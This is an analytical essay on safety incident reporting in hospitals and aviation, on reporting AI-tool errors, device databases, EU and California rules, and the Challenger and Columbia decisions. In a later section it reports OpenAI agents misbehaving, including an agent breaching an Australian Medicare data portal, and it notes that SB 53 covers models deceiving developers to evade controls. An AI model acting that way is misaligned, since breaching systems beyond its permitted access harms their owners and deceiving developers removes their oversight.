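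Other countries have had similar experiences. Dekker and Laursen found that every system that moved to confidentiality received many more reports, and that reporting fell sharply or stopped where court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had filed reports. In 2000, Dutch police prosecuted three controllers over a runway incursion at Schiphol that forced a Delta Air Lines crew to abandon a take-off. Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, cited the case as an example of how prosecution creates a "don't get caught" culture.

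The best-known prosecution in healthcare is that of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In December 2017 she could not find Versed, a sedative, in an electronic medicine cabinet. She used an override that gave her access to more drugs and instead took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died. Vaught admitted the error. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

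The substitution test gives no clear answer here. Vaught's defence was that nurses at the hospital routinely used the override, so many of them would have pressed the same button. Prosecutors emphasised the warnings she missed, including one on the vial that the drug causes paralysis, and it is harder to argue that most nurses would have missed them all. Under Marx's policy, the decisive question would be whether she consciously disregarded the danger. The jury rejected the more serious charge of reckless homicide and convicted her of negligent homicide, which suggests it considered negligence punishable, as Marx's policy does not.

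Nursing organisations warned that the conviction would discourage reporting. The Danish disclosures of 1997 make that fear reasonable, but confirming it would require comparing hospital reports from before and after the trial. Denmark's law would probably not have protected a pilot in the same position, because it excludes accidents. Aviation's strongest protections cover people who report close calls, and a nurse whose patient has died needs some other protection.

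### What hospitals capture

Hospitals had a serious reporting problem long before that trial. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) measured it by having nurses and doctors review the medical records of a random sample of Medicare patients, most of whom are aged 65 or over. Investigators then asked each hospital whether its reporting system contained the cases of harm the reviewers had found.

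HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) covers patients who left hospital in October 2008. The hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured 40 of 293 harm events, about 14 per cent, and only 2 of the 18 that caused death or permanent disability. The missing cases included four deaths from bleeding after blood-thinning drugs, the danger the heparin tool is supposed to control.

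Hospital administrators thought staff had not regarded 62 per cent of all the events as reportable, often because no error was visible or because the harm was a known side effect. Fear of punishment was not their main explanation for the missing reports. A just culture does little to increase reporting when staff do not realise that there is anything to report. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events connected with catheters. An infection is harder to recognise as an incident than a fall because it develops over days and nobody may be able to name the act that caused it. None of the 34 hospitals that investigators interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report.

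The HHS inspector general repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospital systems missed 49 per cent of 266 events and that another 16 per cent were unclear. The hospitals had definitely captured 94 events, or 35 per cent, so the share captured was between 35 and 51 per cent.

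This is much higher than 14 per cent, but the later study counted events found by other surveillance systems as well as those in incident reports. Hospitals most often found these events by reviewing medical records (54 per cent) or monitoring patients in real time (40 per cent). They may have become much better at searching for harm while staff remained about as likely as before to report it.

### Why the number of reports misleads

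The number of reports that reach a safety office is

reports = events × share noticed × share of those reported.

Suppose a hospital has 200 events in a year. Staff notice half and report a fifth of those, so 20 reports arrive. The next year the hospital becomes safer and has 150 events. Staff still notice half, but they now trust their managers and report two fifths, so the number of reports rises to 30.

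| | Events | Share noticed | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| Safer, with more trust | 150 | 50% | 40% | 30 |
| No safer, with more fear | 200 | 50% | 10% | 10 |

A board that sees only the report counts in the last column will worry about the hospital where harm has fallen by a quarter and congratulate the one where staff have become less willing to report. The Global Aviation Information Network's guide makes the opposite mistake. It advises readers to treat any increase in reports as a healthy sign, but reports also increase when more events occur.

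In 1996, Amy Edmondson, an American organisational researcher, compared nursing units and found that the better-led ones reported more errors, probably because nurses there felt freer to discuss them. She later studied this freedom as psychological safety. Vogus and Sutcliffe found fewer reported errors in units with better safety habits. Both results can be right, because good leadership may reduce errors and also increase the share that staff report, so the number of reports can rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

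The equation is more useful when somebody has counted the events independently, as the inspector general did. If staff in 2008 failed to recognise 62 per cent of events as reportable, they recognised 38 per cent. They reported 14 per cent of all events, so the share of recognised events that they reported was

0.14 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.37.

Even if nurses had reported everything they thought reportable, hospitals would have captured only 38 per cent of the harm. To capture more, hospitals would have had to change what staff recognised as harm, or find it without relying on staff reports. The figure is approximate because it rests on administrators' guesses about what their staff were thinking.

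Most organisations have no such independent count. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a reporting programme for American charter and business aviation, and its monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. According to AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025), the foundation's possible explanations included the end of winter weather, better safety and lower participation. AIN thought lower participation might be the most likely explanation, since NASA was still receiving plenty of reports. But the foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* calls the lower yearly volume an encouraging sign of effective safety measures, although the foundation still has to check, as it promises to, that "Reporting Fatigue" is not a factor.

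### Rewards for low counts

A manager who receives a bonus for few reported injuries can earn it by making the work safer or by discouraging reports. Discouraging reports is easier and works sooner. Managers need not threaten anyone, because if a whole team loses its bonus when one member reports a cut hand, colleagues will pressure each other not to report.

Medicare's payment rules give hospitals reasons both to report infections and to avoid finding them. Hospitals can lose money if they do not report certain infections, but Medicare also cuts payments by 1 per cent to the quarter of hospitals with the worst results. A hospital that looks harder for infections than others do may therefore be penalised for finding more.

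HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to outside bodies, but they reported only 5. In one case, staff said a patient had arrived with a bowel infection, although reviewers found it had developed more than three days after admission. The inspector general attributes much of the shortfall to confusion about the rules. The case doesn't prove that money influenced the staff, but a vague definition makes it easy to decide doubtful cases in the hospital's favour.

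Rewarding high report counts would not solve the problem. The Global Aviation Information Network suggests publishing how many reports each department sends, to show staff that others trust the system, but warns against setting a monthly quota. Staff who have to meet a quota will probably report trivial things to fill it.

### Reports that change nothing

Carl Macrae, who studies safety in healthcare and aviation, argued in 2016 that healthcare had put too much effort into collecting reports and too little into acting on them. The inspector general's figures support him. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after 5. In the 2025 study, hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information to follow up, and made improvements after 11.

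Hospitals often declined to investigate reports because they regarded the harm as a known complication. A hospital can reasonably investigate only the cases from which it expects to learn most, but if managers accept every bleed in a patient on a blood thinner as a known complication, they will not discover that some were caused by a wrong dose.

Nationally, the share of hospitalised Medicare patients harmed by their care fell only from 27 per cent in 2008 to 25 per cent in 2018. By then hospitals were recording more of the harm, at least by the broader measure, but they were not preventing much more of it.

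Acting on error reports takes staff and time. Danish air traffic control set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, who write to a controller when a report arrives and again when they finish the analysis. They must complete each investigation within ten weeks. Twice a year all controllers meet in groups to discuss recent cases, with replays of the radar recordings where possible. The service concluded that without useful feedback, staff would see reporting as "paper-pushing". Few hospital wards can offer anything similar, and nurses who hear nothing back about their reports have little reason to file more.

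The sociologist Ron Westrum distinguished three ways organisations treat bad news. In a pathological culture, managers do not want to hear it, and they punish or conceal failures. In a bureaucratic culture, they listen but make only local repairs. In a generative culture, they look for problems and make wider reforms. *Sources of Failure*, a handbook chapter on incident reporting, warns against labelling a whole company this way after an accident. Its example is a fire on the Australian research ship Aurora Australis, where a fuel line split and sprayed diesel onto hot machinery. The operators had tried repeatedly to fix problems with the fuel pipes. Yet they did not tell the surveyors about the flexible hoses they had fitted, and that knowledge was lost as engineers left.

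In 1974, United also made the mistake of fixing a problem only within its own organisation, and the same lack of a shared reporting channel hurt Therac-25 users. The United States has had a national programme for sharing patient safety reports since 2005, but HHS OIG has questioned whether it is reaching its potential.

### Reports without a denominator

You can't judge risk well from even an honest count of reports unless you know how much activity produced it. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 per cent. The number fell because the pandemic had grounded a large part of the fleet, not because crews had become much safer.

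Dividing by the number of flights helps with that problem, but the result is still only a rate of reporting. Danish controllers filed roughly 870 reports in 2002, when the country's airspace handled about 550,000 instrument flights a year, or about 1.6 reports per 1,000 flights. The rate of dangerous events could be two or twenty times as high. Paul Wilson, a Eurocontrol official, told FlightGlobal he believed that probably more than ten air traffic incidents went unreported for each one that a controller reported. The reports themselves could not have confirmed his estimate.

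Airlines can better estimate how often crews report an event if another record also captures it. Suppose flight recorders show that crews flew 50 approaches too fast last year and reported 10 of them. The airline then knows that crews report about a fifth of such approaches. If reports fall to 5 this year while the recorders still show 50, crews are flying too fast as often as before but have become less willing to report it.

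## Reporting errors that involve AI tools

An AI tool can reduce the number of reports without making anyone less willing to file one. Take the hospital with 200 events a year, where staff notice half and report a fifth of those, so 20 reports arrive. It then brings in AI tools that draft notes and recommend treatment. Suppose events rise to 300, staff notice only a fifth of them, and they still report a fifth of what they notice:

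300 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 12.

Events have risen by half, while reports have fallen by 40 per cent. Unnoticed events have risen from 100 to 240. A much better tool that cut events to 120 would also lead to 12 reports that year if staff noticed and reported events at the same rates as before. The board would need another source of information to know which tool it had bought.

### Why an AI error is harder to report than a slip

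When the nurse queried the 50 milligrams, the doctor could see the extra zero in the order, and both knew what had gone wrong and who had done it. An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, can make errors that are much harder to recognise. Suppose it writes "no history of bleeding" after a patient has described a stomach ulcer that bled. The doctor signs the note at the end of a long clinic. Three weeks later another doctor reads it and starts heparin at the full rate, and the patient bleeds.

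Kasneci and Kasneci put plausibility first among the features of the failures that worry them. They also describe "uncertainty laundering", in which a poorly supported output loses every sign of doubt as it becomes a polished document. The signed note is a good example, because the second doctor sees a sentence that a careful colleague could have written. The first doctor is also less likely to catch the error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

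If anyone reports the bleed, they will probably describe it as a known complication of heparin or the result of a badly taken history. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, explain why staff miss such events or attribute them to something else. Staff do not always know that an AI tool is part of their work, and frequent software updates can change its risks. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they seldom see the tool.

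ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, asked 124 people whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Most of them were in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one per cent had, 34 per cent had not and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. One "yes" may stand for a single bad output or for hundreds, so these figures are not error rates. But if a third of a group made up mostly of people responsible for knowing about errors cannot tell whether they have seen one, ordinary staff probably notice only a small share of them.

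Investigators who do receive a report may be unable to reproduce the fault. The timing error in the Therac-25 was hard to find, but the operator and physicist at Tyler could reproduce it by typing the same correction fast enough. A language model may answer the same question differently a minute later, and the vendor may have replaced the model before anyone investigates. The 2026 review *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9 per cent of radiology AI devices authorised in the United States had received software updates. A hospital needs to keep the recording, the original draft and the version number to tell whether an update has fixed the fault.

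The evidence is also split between the hospital, which knows what happened to the patient, and the vendor, which knows how the software produced the note. If the hospital records the bleed as a doctor's error, the vendor never hears about it. If the vendor finds the fault and corrects it in the next update, the hospital may never learn that some of its old notes are wrong.

Some faults in AI tools cannot be detected from a single case. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, imagine a device that estimates an 80 per cent chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. A doctor who sees one healthy patient with that score has nothing to report, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Someone can detect the fault only by comparing all 100 predictions with the outcomes. Staff who report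 honestly would still miss it, so a hospital has to monitor its tools' results as well as collect reports.

### What American device reports contain

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the main American database of harm from medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals now have reporting duties too, which they did not have when the Therac-25 overdoses began.

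Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a study of 823 AI devices. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may report more conscientiously than others, so these are not necessarily the worst products.

Many of the reports lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger than for medical devices in general:

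| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73 per cent figure looks too high. The blank and "no information" entries for location in Babic and colleagues' paper add up to 610 of 943, or 65 per cent, which is still well above 43 per cent. Missing locations matter more for AI than for most devices, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

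The categories are unreliable too. The database contained two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, and neither report gave any reason to connect the death with the device. Babic and colleagues also object to an "injury" report about a heart scan analysis that wrongly cleared a patient, who later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, not to the software. This example is weaker, because the patient got a wrong result from the product and the FDA's rules count user error among the reasons to report. The event belonged in the database whether an analyst or an algorithm made the mistake, although the difference affects how the company should fix it.

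A later study with more data found even less in public records. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found no entry in either source for 826 of the devices, including 22 of the 43 that had been recalled. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed reports filed under other names.

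Ren and colleagues also compared the types of problem reported. Devices with reports of usage problems had about 3.3 times the hazard of recall (95 per cent credible interval 0.97 to 10.71), and devices whose reports contained "insufficient information" had about 3.1 times (0.90 to 12.87). Both intervals extend slightly below 1, so neither rules out there being no association. But 9 of the 18 devices with "insufficient information" reports had been recalled, so a regulator would be unwise to set a report aside because it contains little information.

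A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), shows that even a large rise in reports can prove little. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In the system's first three years or so, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, and the FDA has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to those reports. Two patients who had strokes are suing, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence that it did.

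The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold, from eight in three years to 100 in about four. But the reports do not show how many operations surgeons performed with each version, so the number of reports per operation may not have changed. The lawsuits may also have prompted some reports, and other parts of the device may have changed along with the software.

Reuters counted 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, or 8 per cent, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern broken cables, or AI errors that nobody recognised as such. Researchers cannot easily separate the two, because the standard naming system for medical devices has no codes for AI, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* points out.

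The investigation often falls to the manufacturer. Medtronic reviewed sixteen reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. It concluded that its device had missed only one, and declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case. The company may be right, and it has the best access to the data, but outsiders have to trust its conclusion. The FDA is also less able to check, because about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main technical units left during the government cuts of early 2025.

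### New channels in hospitals and in law

American hospitals received their first joint guidance on the subject in September 2025, when the Joint Commission, the main hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry body, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. This voluntary guidance recommends that hospitals treat an unsafe recommendation, a biased output or a sharp drop in performance after an update like any other patient safety event, including near misses. Hospitals should then send the details, without names, to an independent organisation that can share the lessons.

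The Joint Commission turned the guidance into a voluntary certificate in June 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Incident reporting, one of the guidance's seven elements, has since become less prominent. It is not a separate heading among the certificate's five areas or the eight elements of CHAI's new playbooks, as listed in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certificate's monitoring section could still include it. The guidance also cited CHAI's planned Health AI Registry as an example of voluntary reporting, but CHAI's *Building Trust Together* describes the registry as a place for standard descriptions of AI tools and a common intake pathway for vendors and hospitals. Hospitals still depend mainly on their existing channels for reporting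 incidents.

One of those channels, ECRI's free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices, has run since 1972. In August 2026 it added a way to report errors and near misses involving AI. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found.

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, changed its internal form instead. Staff can flag that an AI tool may have contributed, and a clinician from the AI team then joins the usual review. Joyce and colleagues like this approach because it adds almost no work for the person reporting. But it depends on that person knowing that a tool was involved, and the second doctor in the heparin case did not know. Joyce and colleagues also recommend that hospitals keep a searchable list of every AI tool in use. If the record system used such a list to mark which tools had contributed to a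 patient's chart, the flag would no longer depend on what the reporter knew.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on severity (Jones Walker, 2025). An incident counts as serious only if it led, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms the Act lists, so providers don't have to report a wrong dose that a nurse stops at the bedside.

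This duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier has made the start date less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amendment postponed most of the obligations in Chapter III, which covers high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The National Law Review reports that the date for AI in products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so reporting could in theory start before the postponed obligations do. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and a provider can argue that it has nothing to report until the rules for those systems take effect. For medical devices, the Act as passed in 2024 also limits this duty to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to the EU's device rules.

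The amendment also made the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The office will receive reports of serious incidents, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It will then see incidents with such a system from several countries together, whereas the hospitals using the Therac-25 had no combined view of that machine's incidents.

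California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law is mainly about catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, and it does not cover errors such as a wrong dose of heparin. Developers must also report a death or injury that results from losing control of a model. The law covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

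### How they compare with aviation

| Channel | Who reports | Near misses | Protection | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff | Yes | Names removed, limited immunity from penalties | Alerts, newsletters, a public database |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Hospitals, voluntarily | Yes | Confidential, names removed | Lessons shared with other hospitals |
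| ECRI's network | Clinicians and hospitals, voluntarily | Yes | Confidential | Findings for the sender, hazard reports |
| EU AI Act | Providers, by law | No | No immunity for the provider | Action by the regulator |
| SB 53 | Developers, by law; the public may also report | A few kinds | Reports exempt from public records requests; some staff protected from retaliation | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |

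Aviation's system works largely because the person who reports is the one who made the error or saw it happen. The two laws rely on companies, which were not there when the error happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries and recommends collecting reports from several groups, since each knows something different. It cites a European poll in which 81 per cent of consumers who had had trouble with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a public authority. A nurse will also tell her hospital first, and the AI provider will hear only if the hospital passes the report on.

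Protection for people who report errors is also weaker than in aviation. A nurse who reports that she accepted a wrong dose from an AI tool is admitting that she failed to check it, and a confidential channel outside the hospital does not stop her employer from disciplining her. Joyce and colleagues want lawmakers to consider liability protection for institutions that share what they learn. That would help hospitals exchange information, but the nurse would still depend on her own hospital's just culture for protection.

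Wei and Heim call the aviation system the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that AI companies can copy it. American railways tried to copy it, with NASA again collecting the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme ineffective. AI companies compete more fiercely than airlines and are reluctant to share technical details. Trade unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost none. An error by a general-purpose model may also be discovered in a hospital, a bank or a school, whose staff have no profession or regulator in common.

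Compulsory reporting removes the need to persuade companies to join, but it gives them a reason to interpret narrowly what they must report. Wei and Heim give an example from data security. Some American states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies did not report it even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Under Article 73, a provider can similarly dispute whether its system "indirectly" led to a death when a doctor made the final decision.

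Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems work well for both learning and punishment, and they suggest running a separate system for each, as aviation does. An AI company that must report deaths to a regulator could also report its near misses to a body that cannot penalise it.

### What AI companies disclose

Some developers disclose incidents themselves. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had reported 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Most of the cases dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

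OpenAI publishes more about incidents involving its agents than most companies in other industries publish about their near misses, and other developers can learn from it. But OpenAI decides what counts as an incident and when to publish it. Nobody outside the company knows how many tasks the agents carried out or how many incidents its staff missed. If newspapers treat the company with the longest list of incidents as the most dangerous, every developer will have a reason to keep its list short.

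The people affected may also learn of an error late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Until then, it could not check its other portals for the same weakness. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

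SB 53 would probably not have helped, since a breach with minor effects is unlikely to meet its definition of a reportable incident, and any report would have gone to California rather than to the owner of the affected system. AI incidents need a rule requiring the developer to tell the owner at once and work out the full explanation afterwards.

### AI that reads the reports

AI may also help organisations that collect far more reports than they can study, which is an old problem. Hospital quality leaders told the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) they hoped AI would make safety reports quicker to file, prompt staff for missing details and find patterns across thousands of events. A pattern such as several bleeds after the same software update would be easy to miss if a different person read each report.

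The evidence so far is thin. IHI found little from real hospitals on either the benefits or the risks. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes an attempt to use automated text analysis on reports about AI devices, which was abandoned because it was not accurate enough for such complex material. Teo et al. (2026) had a better result with a structured, AI-assisted way of writing up nursing incidents. But staff chose whether to use it and did so for only about 40 per cent of eligible reports, so those who tried it may have been the most diligent. The study also did not show that patients became safer, or that the AI contributed more than the structure did.

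Even an accurate tool has to cope with how rare the most important reports are. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a month and 100 of them describe an urgent hazard. A tool that finds 90 per cent of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will pick out

90 + 495 = 585 reports.

With the tool, analysts read 585 reports instead of 10,000, and about one in seven of those 585 is urgent. But nobody reads the other reports, and ten of them are urgent. If those ten describe a new kind of failure, missing them is worse than missing ten reports of a familiar one. A hospital could reduce this risk by having people read a random sample of the unflagged reports, which would also show how often the tool misses urgent ones.

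A tool that helps write reports could also do harm by filling an empty field with a likely guess. The database would then look more complete, although nobody would know any more than before. The blanks that Babic and colleagues counted at least show investigators what they still have to find out.

IHI's main worry is that managers will let AI analysis replace discussion among people who know the work. The cardiac catheterisation staff Vogus described learned from their meetings that colleagues' warnings had gone unheard. A summary of the written reports would have included this only if somebody had written it down. An AI tool could choose the cases for such a meeting and leave more time for discussion.

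## How people challenge a dangerous decision

An error report may prevent later accidents, but to prevent an immediate one, somebody has to challenge the dangerous decision before anyone acts on it. The nurse who phoned about the 50-milligram dose noticed it, judged it worth a call and said clearly what was wrong. The doctor listened, and between them they had the power to change the order.

A challenge that fails at any of these five steps fails altogether. If each step succeeds nine times in ten once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole challenge succeeds in

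0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

of cases, so about four in ten dangerous decisions still go ahead.

### How a warning becomes routine

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Joints in its booster rockets relied on pairs of rubber O-rings to hold back hot gas, and one joint failed. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings on returning boosters for years, but they had stopped judging the problem dangerous enough to halt flights.

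The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) describes how engineers and managers, who had expected no damage, first saw it as a sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as acceptable. They reasoned that the second ring would hold if the first failed, and kept flying. They used that decision as the starting point for the next one, and accepted slightly more damage each time.

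Vaughan found that the warnings were easy to misread at the time. Some were mixed, because engineers would trace damage to a cause as small as a piece of lint, correct it, and then see several flights return without trouble. Others were weak. The worst damage up to then came in January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, but nobody expected such cold again or hurried to collect temperature data. By mid-1985 the warnings were routine, because O-rings were eroding on every flight. Engineers had adopted a procedure that positioned the rings better but made erosion more likely, so they took the erosion as confirmation that they understood the joint.

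The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was harsher, concluding that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first did not see that the joint's design was faulty, then left it uncorrected, and finally accepted the danger as part of flying. A NASA project manager had waived a formal launch restriction six times in a row, and the senior officials who authorised flights did not know the restriction existed. Vaughan replies that managers followed every rule for launch decisions. If both accounts are right, the rules allowed a serious warning to stop at a level well below the officials who most needed it.

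Engineers are sometimes right to accept an anomaly, because they have learned that a worrying mark is harmless. Before an accident, it is hard to tell this apart from normalisation. One safeguard is for the team to write down before a flight how much damage would make them stop, and to treat any later change to that limit as a separate decision.

At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, doctors became used to an unacceptably high death rate among children who had heart surgery. Surgeons kept operating until the Department of Health intervened. An inquiry found that as many as 35 deaths over five years had been preventable. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, had been raising concerns about the results for several years.

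Weick and Sutcliffe (2012), in *Hospitals as cultures of entrapment*, ask how the hospital's culture let this continue. By entrapment they mean that people who have publicly committed to a course of action keep finding reasons to justify it. A surgeon may explain a death by how ill the child was, and in any single case that may be true, but the surgeon can give the same explanation for the next death. Only a comparison with other hospitals, adjusted for how ill their patients were, can show that illness no longer fully explains the deaths.

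### A question in the cockpit

On 27 March 1977, fog covered the runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife. The captain of a KLM Boeing 747 began his take-off while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway ahead of him. The collision killed 583 people.

Two members of the KLM crew seem to have had doubts. The first officer told the tower that they were "now at take-off", a non-standard phrase that the controller took to mean the aircraft was waiting in position. The flight engineer then asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain said it was and continued the take-off.

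The engineer noticed the danger and spoke up, but asked a question, which a confident captain can answer without checking anything. If the engineer had said that Pan Am might still be on the runway and that they should stop, the captain would have had to reject a warning before continuing.

Weick (1990), in *The Vulnerable System*, explains why he may not have put it that way. A bombing at the intended destination had interrupted the crew's routine, the delay was growing, and the captain was senior and much admired. Weick argues that under stress people fall back on their oldest habits and accept the most powerful person's view of what is happening. Junior crew members then find it hardest to speak when the captain most needs to hear them. This is a plausible reading of one accident, reconstructed from transcripts and reports. It cannot show how much of the silence came from rank, haste,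 or uncertainty about what the radio messages meant.

### Who has to prove what

Thiokol's engineers spoke far more plainly on the night before Challenger's launch. The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). In a teleconference with NASA staff, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

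George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was appalled by the contractor's recommendation not to launch but would not go against it, so at that point the challenge had succeeded.

Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. During that half hour, according to Vaughan, the top decision maker at Marshall was listing the people to call to cancel the launch. At Thiokol, the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against launching. Thompson walked up the table to sketch the joint for the managers, and stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then reversed the recommendation not to launch.

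Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Earlier reviews had always required them to show that the shuttle was ready. Lund agreed that the roles had switched, and said he had not realised this until days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held.

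The engineers should have needed much less than proof. Suppose that waiting lowers the chance of a disaster by *p*, that a disaster would cost *L*, and that waiting costs *C*. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If losing a shuttle and its crew is at least 1,000 times as bad as losing a day, a one-day delay is worth it when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 1,000. An experienced engineer's well-founded suspicion can easily justify estimating a reduction that large.

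NASA's managers had reasons to push back. Thiokol proposed a limit of 53°F, yet its charts included a test in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F and a flight with damage at 75°F. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern. Vaughan reports that all but two of the engineers thought the analysis flawed. She also reports that some favoured launching, although Boisjoly remembered none saying so. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

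But NASA could have waited for a warmer day without deciding on the permanent rule that night. Vaughan argues that the agency should not have demanded quantitative evidence for a decision not to launch, though it was right to demand it for a decision to launch.

When the teleconference resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. The NASA staff did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other sites had expected a cancellation. Marshall's director, William Lucas, could not act on the engineers' opposition because he had not heard about it. He later testified that he would have objected had he known, though that is easy to say after a disaster.

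### Asking without authority

Seventeen years later, engineers again saw the danger and could not get managers to act. A large piece of foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers found the strike on film the next day, but no camera clearly showed the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted three requests for pictures and eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

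One request for pictures nearly succeeded. Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, telephoned a Defense Department representative, and military staff began looking for equipment that could take them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no. She did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

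Ham later told reporters that she had never received a formal request (Harwood, 2003, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*). She may well have been right, because the engineers had sent theirs through their own department rather than mission control. But a manager who wants to know about danger cannot wait for a formal request, and Ham already knew that somebody was asking.

A contractor's manager told the engineers that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked what this meant, most of the team shrugged. The engineers needed pictures to assess the damage, but had to show that the damage was bad before they could get them.

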